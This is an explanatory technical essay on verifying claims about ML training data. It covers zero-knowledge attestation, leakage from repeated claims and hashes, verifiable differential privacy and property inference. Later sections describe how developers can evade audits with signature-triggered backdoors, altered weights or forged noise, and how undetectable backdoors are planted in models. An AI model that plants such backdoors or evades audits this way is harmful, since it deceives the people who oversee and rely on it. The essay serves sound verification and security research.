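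A correctly signed record may still be wrong, because the technician may have entered the wrong sex. The hospital could also include the same woman's signed record 100 times, unless the proof checks that all the records are different. Much existing data, including most text on the web, has no such signature. Developers also crop images and clean text before training, so the original signature no longer matches. They would have to prove that they made only permitted changes, and the survey lists such proofs among the work researchers still need to do.

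A trusted authority could instead vouch for a whole dataset. In *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for language models, an authority authenticates and signs datasets, and the company running the model proves it used an authorised one. Users learn the dataset's published description but not its contents. The system is designed to withstand a dishonest company and curious users, but assumes the authority is honest.

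This could work well for data that an authority already holds. A statistics office could publish a commitment to its census data as a reference value, much like the hashes of known-good software in remote attestation. A developer could then prove that it had trained on exactly that data. But an authority would first have to examine a hospital's own X-rays, so another party would see them, and the authority might miss errors that only the hospital could recognise.

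The authority could publish a statistic instead, such as the usual share of women among patients who have hand X-rays. A hospital that claimed a very different share would have to explain why. But a dishonest hospital could alter its records to match the published figure.

A verifier can reduce the risk by giving up a little confidentiality. She could choose 30 of the 1,000 commitments at random and have the hospital open them for an inspector, who would check the records against the admissions register. If the hospital had falsified 100 records, the chance of the sample including none of them would be about 4%. The other 970 patients' records would stay hidden. The check depends on a reliable register, and it would probably fail to catch a hospital that had falsified only a few records.

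### Questions for comparing methods

Duddu and colleagues judge attestation methods by whether they keep the data confidential, give correct results, withstand a dishonest prover and run at an acceptable cost. These questions make those requirements more specific and add the problem of genuine records:

- What exactly does the evidence establish about the model, and does it rule out training on undeclared data? Liu and Sharma warn that statistical checks can confirm the declared data but often miss additions.
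- Which parties cannot see the data, and does that remain true if they collude or act maliciously?
- What else do those parties learn, such as the number of records or the model's weights?
- Could someone who keeps the evidence recover the data later with more computing power?
- How often would the verifier accept a false claim from a dishonest developer, or reject a true one?
- Who vouches that the records are genuine and correctly labelled?
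- Can anyone check the evidence, or only the verifier who took part?
- How much computing and communication does the method need, and who has to provide it?

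## What a true claim can still reveal about the data

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything about the data except the claim, so it cannot protect anything the claim itself reveals. If a hospital proves that all 1,000 patients in its training data have diabetes, the verifier learns every patient's diagnosis. Most claims reveal far less on their own. They usually become a risk to confidentiality when somebody combines several of them, or combines one with facts from elsewhere.

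### Two counts

Suppose the hospital proves that 412 of its 1,000 records show diabetes. The next day it adds one patient's record and proves that 413 of 1,001 do. Each claim gives only a total, but anyone who knows whose record the hospital added can compare the two and learn that this patient has diabetes. If the second count had stayed at 412, they would have learned that the patient does not.

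The verifier needs only the two claims to do this subtraction, so neither proof causes the leak. The proofs make her result more certain, because they rule out a miscount by the hospital. The same subtraction works when a patient withdraws their record, or when the hospital attests counts for two groups that differ by one person.

Rounding doesn't always protect the new patient. To one decimal place, 412 of 1,000 is 41.2%. The next day's figure is 41.3% if she has diabetes and 41.2% if she doesn't, so it still reveals her diagnosis. Rounding to whole percentages would hide it, because both figures round to 41%. But if the first count had been 415, the hospital would have published 42%, and the next day's figure would be 42% if she has diabetes and 41% if she doesn't.

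### Ten yes-or-no questions

The hospital could refuse to give counts and prove only threshold claims, such as that at least 400 records show diabetes. Each claim reveals only a range, but a series of them can reveal the exact count. Suppose the hospital has 1,023 records, of which 412 show diabetes. The verifier starts with 1,024 possible counts, from 0 to 1,023, and requests claims that each halve the remaining range until only 412 remains.

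| Claim requested | Can the hospital prove it? | Counts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 512 | No | 0–511 |
| At least 256 | Yes | 256–511 |
| At least 384 | Yes | 384–511 |
| At least 448 | No | 384–447 |
| At least 416 | No | 384–415 |
| At least 400 | Yes | 400–415 |
| At least 408 | Yes | 408–415 |
| At least 412 | Yes | 412–415 |
| At least 414 | No | 412–413 |
| At least 413 | No | 412 |

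In general, *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. A refusal can count as a "no": if the hospital supplies a proof whenever it can and declines whenever it can't, declining reveals that the claim is false.

The verifier has to choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer. Ten thresholds fixed in advance would divide the 1,024 values into only eleven ranges, of about 93 values each. Systems such as ZkAudit let auditors keep requesting new calculations on the same committed data, which helps them follow up a suspicion but also allows this kind of search.

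### Hashes of short records

Data can also leak through the hashes that a developer publishes to fix its records. An outsider can identify a record containing only a patient's sex and age by hashing every possibility, and adding a few more details does not prevent this. Suppose each record contains a birth date within the last 100 years, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes. The number of possible records is

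$$36{,}525 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 73{,}050{,}000$$

An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so an outsider could hash all 73 million possible records in 73 seconds and compare the results with the hospital's list of hashes. Someone who already knows a patient's birth date and sex has only 1,000 codes to try. Publishing only the root of a Merkle tree avoids most of this exposure, but the proof that one record belongs to the tree includes the hash of the record next to it, so whoever receives the proof could try to guess that neighbouring record.

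The remedy is the random number, often called a salt, that turns a hash into a commitment. If each record has its own secret 128-bit salt, an outsider would have to combine every guess about the record with about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible salts. The salt must stay secret because anyone who knows it can include it in each guess.

But a secret salt also stops outsiders from checking their own records. Without one, a patient could hash her record and look for the hash on the list, and an author could do the same with an article. Leaving out the salt is fairly safe for the article because nobody will guess a thousand words of text, though anyone who has a copy can find out whether the developer used it. The author wants that, but a patient whose insurer holds a copy of her record may not. The hospital could give each patient the salt for her own record, but an author can hardly rely on a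 developer who copied her work to send her one.

### Pooled genetic data

Many studies look for the genetic causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who don't at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Geneticists used to publish how common each variant was in each group, and assumed that nobody could identify individuals from these pooled figures. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who has a person's genetic profile can use the figures to tell whether that person was in the group. If everyone in the group has the disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis.

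Everyone has two copies of most positions, so the share of a person's copies that carry a variant, Y, is 0, ½ or 1. Homer and colleagues compared it with the variant's frequency in the group, M, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, P. For position *j* they calculated

$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive when the person resembles the group more than the reference population. Suppose the variant has a frequency of 0.4 in the population and a woman carries it on both copies. Her presence in a group of 1,000 raises the expected frequency there to 0.4006, so D is 0.0006 on average. Chance alone makes the frequency in a group of that size vary by about 0.011, so a single position is useless as evidence. But her presence pulls every position slightly towards her own profile, while the chance variations go both ways and mostly cancel. Over *s* positions the test statistic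 is

$$T = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much D varies between positions. In simulations, 50,000 positions were enough to detect one person in a pool of 1,000. The researchers also mixed real DNA. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they correctly identified everyone who had contributed, with no false positives, even where each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA.

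The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed pooled files from its public databases on August 25, 2008, four days before the paper's publication, according to an NIH background note (2008). Scientists could still apply for access (NIH, *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access*, 2008). The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also closed public access to such data. Scientists disagreed widely about the decision, according to the introduction to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009).

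In May 2019 NIH reopened most of these results. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) describes the privacy risk as very low, because an attacker must already have the person's genetic information, and cites public comments that the scientific benefits outweighed the risk. Institutions can still restrict results from some studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising conditions. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* later weakened the reassurance somewhat by describing a way to detect a rare sequence of linked variants in a database from summary statistics alone, without anyone's full profile. An attacker would still have to connect that sequence to a person. In a December 2025 draft policy, NIH (2025) still listed summary results among data that typically should not need access controls.

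A cryptographic proof that every published frequency was correct would not have protected the participants. Similarly, if a developer attests thousands of statistics about its training data, proving them correct does not protect the data, even if each statistic is harmless alone.

### Coarser claims and fewer of them

The simplest remedy is to claim less. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 records proves only that at least 40% of them show diabetes. If 412 do, the hospital can repeat the claim after adding a patient whether or not she has diabetes, so the verifier learns nothing about her. This fails if the count is close to the threshold. If exactly 400 records show diabetes and the new patient does not have it, the share falls to 39.96% and the hospital can no longer prove the claim. The verifier can then work out both her diagnosis and the exact count.

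The hospital can also limit the number of claims. The limit has to apply to the whole dataset, not to each verifier, because verifiers can pool their answers. Ideally, the hospital and its verifiers agree on the list of claims before anyone sees a result, which rules out the search in the table. The hospital can wait until it has 100 new records before making another claim, so that a change in the count reflects the whole batch. But a verifier who knows 99 of those patients' diagnoses can still work out the last one.

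Limits also prevent honest auditors from following up on what they find, and do not cover other sources of information. For example, a trained model can leak statistics of its training data, as Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Distribution Inference Risks*.

### How much noise a count needs

Differential privacy adds random noise to each result to limit the effect of any one record, no matter what the verifier already knows. In the version many practical systems use, one record can raise the probability of a result to at most e<sup>ε</sup> times what it would otherwise be, plus a small amount δ.

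The hospital can make suitable noise by flipping coins. It flips *n* fair coins, adds the number of heads to the true count and subtracts *n*/2, the expected number. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, give the resulting privacy level as

$$\varepsilon = 10\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, *n* is 100 × ln(2,000,000), or about 1,450 coins. The standard deviation of the noise is half the square root of *n*, or about 19, so the published count will usually be within 37 of the true one. The hospital might publish 425 on the first day and 398 on the second, and nobody could tell from these counts whether the patient it added has diabetes.

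The required noise does not grow with the dataset, so an error of 19 is nearly two percentage points in a dataset of 1,000 records but about 0.002 points in a dataset of a million. Laplace noise, the textbook choice, would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 for the same ε, but a sum of coin flips is easier to verify.

Repeated claims weaken the protection because their values of ε add. Ten counts at ε = 1 could together allow ε = 10, and e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, which is too high to provide much protection. If the hospital wants a total of 1, each of the ten counts can use only ε = 0.1, and the coin-flip noise rises to about 190, too much for a useful count of 1,000 records. The hospital has to set a total in advance and stop making claims when it reaches that total.

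### Noise as a cover for a false result

Noise makes threshold claims harder to establish. Suppose a verifier requires at least 400 cases and accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a hospital that has fewer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 19, she must require a published count of at least about 437. A hospital with 412 cases meets the requirement but would pass only about one time in ten. Such errors can lead to disputes. Biswas and Cormode note that Alabama sued in 2021 over the use of differential privacy in the US census, citing the errors it introduces.

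A dishonest hospital can also exploit the noise. If it has only 385 cases, it can publish 405 and say that the noise was +20. Randomly drawn noise would lift its count to 400 or more about 22% of the time, so the result would not look suspicious. The hospital could also draw random noise repeatedly and publish the first result of 400 or more, which would take four or five attempts on average. The verifier cannot ask to see the noise, because subtracting it would reveal the true count.

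Biswas and Cormode therefore require the publisher to prove that the noise was honest without revealing it. Applied to the hospital, their method works as follows:

1. The hospital commits to a 0 or 1 for each patient's diagnosis and to about 1,450 secret bits. It proves in zero knowledge that every committed value is 0 or 1.
2. The hospital and the verifier generate the same number of public coin flips. For each one, both commit to a random number before either reveals it, and the sum of the two determines the result. The coin is fair if at least one of them chose at random.
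3. For each coin that lands heads, they switch the corresponding secret bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The verifier can do this to the commitment without knowing the bit.
4. Both combine all the commitments into a single commitment to the total. The hospital opens only this one.

The hospital cannot bias the noise because it chose its bits before it knew the coins, and the verifier cannot subtract the noise because she never sees those bits. But the hospital can calculate the total before opening it and abandon the run if it dislikes the result. The verifier should therefore count an abandoned run as a failure instead of letting the hospital start again.

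*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses the same ordering for people who add noise to their own data before sending it to a server. Each person commits to her input and her share of the randomness before she receives the server's share. Biswas and Cormode also prove that, as with commitments, no such method can be secure against both a publisher and a verifier who have unlimited computing power.

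### Why querying a model cannot show that its training was private

A developer can also train a whole model with differential privacy. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the training program limits how far any one record can move the weights at each step, then adds noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which uses certified hardware to check such training, lists ways a developer could cheat: skipping the limit, using less noise than declared, reusing old noise, or applying the protection to only some of the steps. A developer might be tempted to cheat because noise tends to make a model less accurate.

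Auditors often test the claim by planting canary records in the training data and trying to detect them afterwards. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes these audits by the access they require. A white-box auditor can examine the intermediate models, while a black-box auditor can only insert canaries at the start and observe how the finished model responds to them.

An audit can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but not that it leaks no more. Black-box audits also miss much of the leakage. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for training with ε = 4, existing black-box methods that use a single training run could show only that ε was at least about 1.3. At ε = 1.3, a result can be up to 3.7 times as likely with a record in the training data as without it, compared with up to 55 times at ε = 4.

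Better statistics would not solve the problem if the developer is dishonest. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2026, first released in December 2025), Bell, Thudi and colleagues proved that a developer can pass any black-box audit while offering no privacy at all. Their construction is a service with a backdoor. The service checks one part of each query for a valid digital signature and returns the training data if it finds one. Otherwise, it answers using a privately trained model.

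An auditor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, so she will practically never trigger the backdoor, however many queries she sends. The developer's partners, who have the key, can get the data whenever they like. The same trick works on a service that trains models for others, where the customer hides the signature in the dataset they submit. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover an auditor who can read the code the service runs, since she could see the signature check.

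### Certifying private training

To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence about the training itself. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes two earlier systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to provide this evidence. VerDP proves that a developer answered a query on private data correctly and with differential privacy, and Confidential-DPproof does the same for DP-SGD training. But proving every training step is slow. Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a simple handwritten-digit classifier.

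Bell and colleagues reduced the work by choosing a training method whose result is easier to check than to find. The developer commits to all its records and divides them into groups, with half the records in the first group, a quarter in the next and so on. For each group, it looks for the weights that minimise the error on those records plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The penalty limits how far any one record can shift the best weights, and that limit determines how much noise the developer must add before moving to the next group.

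The developer proves in zero knowledge that the gradient (the slope of the error as the weights change) is close to zero on the committed records, as it would be at a minimum of the error. This takes one gradient calculation per record, and the verifier does not need to know how the developer found the weights. The developer and verifier then generate the noise together. The developer commits to secret random bits, the verifier sends random bits of her own, and a fixed procedure turns the combined bits into noise with the right distribution, which stays hidden inside a commitment.

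If the verifier's random bits come from a public source, anyone who trusts that source can check the record of the exchange later. Bell and colleagues suggest using the randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. A developer and verifier can combine it with other sources, and the result is random as long as at least one of the sources is.

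In experiments on 60,000 images of digits, verification took about three hours on a laptop. Compared with the earlier system, the verifier had to check 60,000 gradients instead of more than 200,000, and far fewer noise values. The software does not support public checking, so the three-hour figure applies to a single verifier who takes part in the exchange.

Verification takes less work than training, as the paper claims, if work is measured by the number of gradient calculations. But in these experiments, training took less than 20 seconds on a graphics card and verification took hundreds of times as long, because calculating a gradient inside a zero-knowledge proof is vastly slower than calculating it normally. Verification time also grows in proportion to the number of records, so 60 million records would take about four months at the same rate.

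The method works only for convex models, whose error has a single valley, so a zero gradient means the developer has found the bottom. Ordinary neural networks are not convex, although a developer could use the method to train just the last layer of one. Bell and colleagues also leave open how to verify that a developer chose its training settings privately, which matters because trying many settings on the same records and keeping the best can itself leak information.

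A certificate can be valid even when there are problems with the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can pass cryptographic audits, including audits of private training, by forging the training data and then training on it honestly. Duplicate records are a simpler problem. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, so if a hospital includes the same patient 50 times, a certificate for ε = 1 guarantees her only ε = 50.

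## Judging the data from the finished model

Certifying every step of training is slow, so it would help if a verifier could examine only the finished model. This works badly for single records, because nobody can establish the error rate of membership inference on a large commercial model. A statistic about the whole dataset should be easier to recover, since every record contributes to it.

Researchers call this property inference, and they first studied it as an attack. According to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), Ateniese and colleagues introduced the attack on hidden Markov models and support vector machines, two older kinds of model, and Ganju and colleagues extended it to neural networks. The attacker usually has to decide which of two possibilities is true, such as whether 80% or 50% of the patients in a hospital's data were men.

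In their work on distributional properties, Duddu and colleagues turned the attack into an attestation method. A hospital that wants to pass a check has a reason to hand over its model's weights, which an attacker rarely sees. The method has to meet their four requirements for any attestation: confidentiality, correct results, robustness against a dishonest prover and acceptable overhead.

### A classifier that reads weights

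Suppose a regulator wants to check that half of the X-rays behind a hospital's model show women. She would proceed as follows:

1. She collects X-rays of her own from the same population as the hospital's.
2. She draws many training sets from them, with shares of women from 20% to 80%.
3. She trains a model on each set. These shadow models imitate the ones that hospitals might submit.
4. She trains an attestation classifier on the shadow models' weights, so that it learns to tell models with the required share of women from all the others.
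5. She gives the hospital's weights to the classifier, which accepts or rejects the claim.

The classifier reads only the first layer of weights, because earlier research found that this layer reflects such statistics better than later layers. It also ignores the order of the neurons, since listing the same neurons in a different order doesn't change a network's behaviour.

Duddu and colleagues tried this on three datasets. One model estimated age from hand X-rays, and another predicted the subject of a paper from a citation network in which papers had between 9 and 17 links on average. The third used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They tested the census model separately for the share of women and the share of white people, both of which ranged from 0% to 100%.

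The classifier often could not tell neighbouring values apart, so the researchers relaxed most of the claims. A model trained on data that was 40% or 60% women also counted as meeting a requirement of 50%, so a hospital that passes has shown only that the share of women in its training data is around half.

Training 1,000 shadow models and ten attestation classifiers for the X-rays took only a little over six hours on one graphics processor, and the census models took about an hour. The regulator can use the same classifier for every hospital that makes the same claim. But this method would be far too expensive for a large language model. If one training run costs $10 million, 1,000 shadow models would cost $10 billion.

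### How often honest provers pass

Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to accept 5% of false claims and measured how many true claims it accepted.

| Task | True claims accepted at the lowest value | Worst result in between | True claims accepted at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, share of women | 96% (at 20%) | 39% (at 60%) | 95% (at 80%) |
| Citation network, links per paper | 100% (at 9) | 24% (at 11) | 100% (at 17) |
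| Census, share of women | 100% (at 0%) | 12% (at 40% and 70%) | 100% (at 100%) |
| Census, share of white people | 100% (at 0%) | 5% (at 70%) | 100% (at 100%) |

The test works well for extreme proportions but badly for intermediate ones. When the census data was about 70% white, the classifier accepted true claims no more often than false ones. This limits the test's usefulness to regulators, who are more likely to ask whether a dataset resembles the population than whether it consists entirely of men.

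The researchers say the pattern arises because models trained on extreme data are easier to tell apart. In the census task, this may be because sex and race are inputs to the network. If no record describes a woman, the input for "woman" may always be zero, in which case training would never change the weights attached to it, and a classifier could learn to recognise the unchanged weights.

A more realistic requirement for the X-rays is that half of them come from women, and the classifier accepted 53% of true claims to meet it. If half of all hospitals told the truth, about 91% of those that passed would be honest, but so would a third of those that failed. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence of honesty, but failing is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The false acceptance rate of one in twenty is still much higher than the one in a million that a cryptographic proof can easily achieve.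 A dishonest hospital could also train 20 versions of its model and submit each of them, which would give it a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted if the errors were independent.

The experiments also favoured the regulator, because she and the hospital drew their records from the same original dataset. In practice her X-rays might come from different machines or older patients. The hospital's weights could then differ from those the classifier was trained on for reasons unrelated to the share of women.

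### Altered weights

A dishonest hospital can adjust its model's weights to pass the test. It has no access to the regulator's classifier, but it can train an imitation, much as attackers train surrogates of malware classifiers. It calculates small changes to the first-layer weights, at most about 0.03 each, that make the imitation accept the model. Then it freezes the first layer and trains the others a little longer to recover any lost accuracy.

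In the citation task, this fooled the regulator's classifier every time, whatever value the prover claimed. It also worked every time the prover claimed that half the X-rays were of women, though the altered models' accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. Most of the other altered models lost three percentage points or less, and many lost nothing.

Duddu and colleagues responded with adversarial training. They added altered shadow models, labelled with the true share, to the classifier's training set. The table shows some of the results.

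| Claim | Altered models accepted before retraining | Altered models accepted after | True claims accepted before retraining | True claims accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 50% women | 100% | 0% | 53% | 43% |
| X-rays, 60% women | 28% | 25% | 39% | 26% |
| Citations, 15 links per paper | 100% | 0% | 87% | 66% |
| Census, 20% white | 60% | 8% | 75% | 66% |
| Census, 60% white | 31% | 31% | 13% | 10% |
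| Census, 80% white | 10% | 19% | 65% | 66% |

They conclude that retraining made the test robust, which is true of the citation task and most X-ray claims. In the census tasks, however, the retrained classifier still accepted up to 35% of altered models, and for one claim in the table it accepted more than before retraining. It also often rejected more honest provers. A prover might also alter its weights in a way that the regulator did not include in the retraining.

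### Calculating on divided data

Because the quick test is unreliable, Duddu and colleagues back it up with a cryptographic one, their two-server computation, in which each server holds only a random-looking share of every number. An example with three patients, again using remainders after division by 100, shows how the servers can count women they cannot see:

| Patient | Secret value (1 = woman) | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
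|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Remainder of the total | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each server adds up its own column without exchanging any messages with the other. The two totals, 24 and 78, add up to 102, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 100. That remainder is the number of women. With real datasets, the servers use a number much larger than 100 so that the count cannot wrap around.

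Multiplication is harder. If *x* and *y* are secret, their product includes server 1's share of *x* times server 2's share of *y*, and neither server has both. In the standard solution, the servers start with shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*. They reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* to each other, which gives nothing away because *a* and *b* are random and secret. They then use the identity

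$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

Each server can work out its share of the right-hand side, because it only has to multiply its shares by numbers that both servers know. But the servers must communicate whenever they multiply two secret numbers, and training a network consists largely of multiplications.

Nearly all the measured overhead comes from establishing that the model was trained on the dataset. Counting the women in the dataset required the servers to exchange about 0.01 gigabytes, while training required between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes. Sending 1,438 gigabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take more than three hours. These figures are for small networks, and the one for the census data had hidden layers of only 32, 16 and 8 neurons.

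### Combining the two tests

The hybrid scheme runs the test that needs less computation first and uses the servers only when necessary. It has two versions, depending on which error the verifier wants to limit.

If she limits false acceptances to 5%, a hospital that fails the quick test can appeal and have the servers repeat the check, so honest hospitals always pass in the end. The saving depends on how many appeal. With the retrained classifier, about 3 in 100 honest hospitals claiming 20% women would have to appeal, compared with 57 in 100 claiming 50%. For census data that is 70% white, 90 in 100 honest provers would need the servers, so the quick test would save very little. Appeals don't correct false acceptances, because a dishonest hospital that passes the quick test has no reason to ask for another check.

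If the verifier instead limits false rejections to 5%, she accepts more false claims and sends a random selection of accepted hospitals to the servers. Suppose 100 honest and 100 dishonest hospitals claim that half their X-rays show women. The retrained classifier would accept about 95 of the honest ones and 41 of the dishonest ones. If the verifier spot-checked half of these 136 hospitals, she would expect to catch about 20 of the 41. She could catch all 41 by checking all 136, but she would then avoid checking only the hospitals that the quick test had rejected.

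The hybrid scheme is a sensible way to limit the use of a resource-intensive check, and spot checks may deter some hospitals from lying. But the scheme is only as sound as the quick test unless the verifier is willing to run many cryptographic checks.

### What else the weights give away

Duddu and colleagues write that all their methods meet the confidentiality requirement by design, because the verifier never sees a training record. This overstates the confidentiality of the quick test, which requires the hospital to hand over its model's weights and works only because weights contain information about the training data. A regulator who has trained a classifier for the share of women could train another in a few more hours for the share of patients with a certain disease. The quick test is also not zero-knowledge, since no simulator could produce the hospital's weights from the claim alone.

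The researchers respond to this objection by saying that their semi-honest verifier "can be trusted not to mount other inference attacks". But a verifier could follow every agreed step and still study the weights afterwards, so the researchers are assuming more than semi-honesty.

If the verifier cannot be trusted this far, they suggest using the cryptographic test alone, using a trusted execution environment, or training with differential privacy. The cryptographic test alone does not solve the problem in their implementation, because their servers send the verifier the trained model as well as the result. Differential privacy would not hide facts about the whole dataset.

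How much this matters depends on who the verifier is. A customer who buys the model gets its weights anyway, so the test exposes nothing new. A regulator, or a customer who only sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, would not otherwise have the weights.

Keeping the weights secret may not be enough either. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, studied language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on conversations between patients and doctors. Their simpler attack needs only ordinary access to the model. The attacker sends an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and lets the model continue it many times. They label each result as describing a woman, a man or neither clearly, and estimate

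$$\text{share of women} = \frac{\text{texts about women}}{\text{texts about women} + \text{texts about men}}$$

The attacks assume that a model trained mostly on women's conversations will tend to write about women. The more elaborate attack requires the attacker to have similar conversations and know how the developer fine-tuned the model. The attacker fine-tunes shadow models on data with different shares of women's conversations, counts how often certain words appear in each model's output, and trains a program to estimate the share from those counts.

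Huang and colleagues report that the two attacks succeeded in different circumstances. The simple attack worked well on models that had learned to write both sides of the conversation. The attack based on word counts worked better on models that had learned only to give the doctor's answers, when the patient's question was the main clue to the property. Besides gender, the researchers tested whether the attacks could estimate how common mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth were in the data. A medical practice might well consider such figures confidential.

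A verifier could use the same methods to check a claim about a chatbot without receiving its weights. These methods work only if the model leaks information about its training data, so better confidentiality makes them less useful as evidence. The title of *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* suggests that alignment, the further training that shapes how a chatbot behaves, may improve confidentiality in this way. If it does, it would also make attestation by property inference less reliable.

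### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even a perfect classifier for the share of women in the training data would not show whether the developer had trained the model honestly. Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, nobody can find this out by inspection.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

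One construction uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone with the private key can then change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering that input. Anyone without the key would need an unrealistic amount of computing to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree.

In the hybrid scheme, the hospital submits one copy of its model for the quick test and the servers train another. Duddu and colleagues suggest sending arbitrary inputs to both copies and checking that the outputs are equal. A copy with a signature backdoor would pass this comparison. The verifier can avoid the problem by using only the copy that the servers trained.

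Like the signature trick that defeats privacy audits, this backdoor stays hidden only from someone who cannot read the model's code. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, a company can plant a backdoor that a bank cannot detect even with the weights, architecture and training data. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers at the start. Revealing those numbers afterwards does not help the bank, because they look random to anyone without the key.

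The proofs depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another is the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to each other, that someone has hidden in a random network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier work does not show that the key gives its holder an advantage. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the key holder's, so the owner of the undetectable backdoor may gain nothing from it.

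### A hidden pattern in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors in networks with many layers, and these backdoors do give an advantage. The first layer of each network is a table **A** of random numbers that turns *n* input numbers into a shorter list of *m* numbers and does not change during training. The later layers, *g*, must roughly preserve distances, so that small differences stay small and large ones stay large. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

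The trainer first picks a secret list **z** of *n* values, each +1 or −1. It then draws the rows of **A** at random, but in such a way that **Az** is almost zero. For any input **x**,

$$M(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{z}) = g(\mathbf{Ax} + \mathbf{Az}) \approx g(\mathbf{Ax}) = M(\mathbf{x})$$

The trainer can therefore add **z** to any input and get almost the same output from the model. To find a suitable **z** efficiently, someone who has only **A** would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

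The backdoor stays hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power. Such a detector could try every possible **z** and find one that works, but this would not prove that there is a backdoor, because an honestly drawn table usually has such lists too, although an honest trainer does not know any of them.

The two kinds of table differ slightly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(*m*/*n*), while the trainer's advantage grows as 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>. With 10,000 inputs (*n*) and a first layer that reduces them to 100 numbers (*m*), the distance would be about 0.1 and 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> would be 2<sup>100</sup>. A detector shown a single model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would then guess right at most 55% of the time.

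One simple test that comes close to this limit is to add up the squares of the million numbers in the table. The total should be about 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 100 less for a backdoored one. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one honest table to the next, so a shortfall of 100 is hardly suspicious.

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing. By the network's measure, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much more similar to the original than a picture of another boot was. The network reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so the approximate formulas do not imply a large advantage or much concealment. The researchers leave a precise estimate for such practical settings to future work.

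The backdoor lets its owner alter an input with almost no effect on the model's output, which could help someone get an altered file or picture past a filter. It does not let the owner choose the output. The proof covers a restricted kind of network and does not apply to ordinary language models, where the first layer changes during training and later layers need not preserve distances.

A developer could also use this trick honestly, to prove ownership of a model. It would keep **z** secret and later show that the model gives nearly the same output for **z** as for an input of all zeros, which a verifier can check with only two queries. Unlike a trigger set, the secret is not in the training data, so the developer could show someone the entire dataset without revealing it. The developer can use the secret only once unless it adds a zero-knowledge proof.

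A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Further training is unreliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without detecting them first. One of them removes every backdoor from a model, provided the correct answers come close to following a certain kind of mathematical pattern. To rely on this method, a bank would have to know that its loan decisions meet that condition.

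### Why the random numbers matter too

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training while using exactly the right data. It could truthfully attest that the model came from the agreed dataset, that half the records describe women and that training followed the stated algorithm. An attestation meant to exclude such backdoors therefore has to cover the random numbers too.

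*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted through labels are fundamentally easier to uncover. An attacker who mislabels training examples teaches the model a rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples of that rule as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model to learn.

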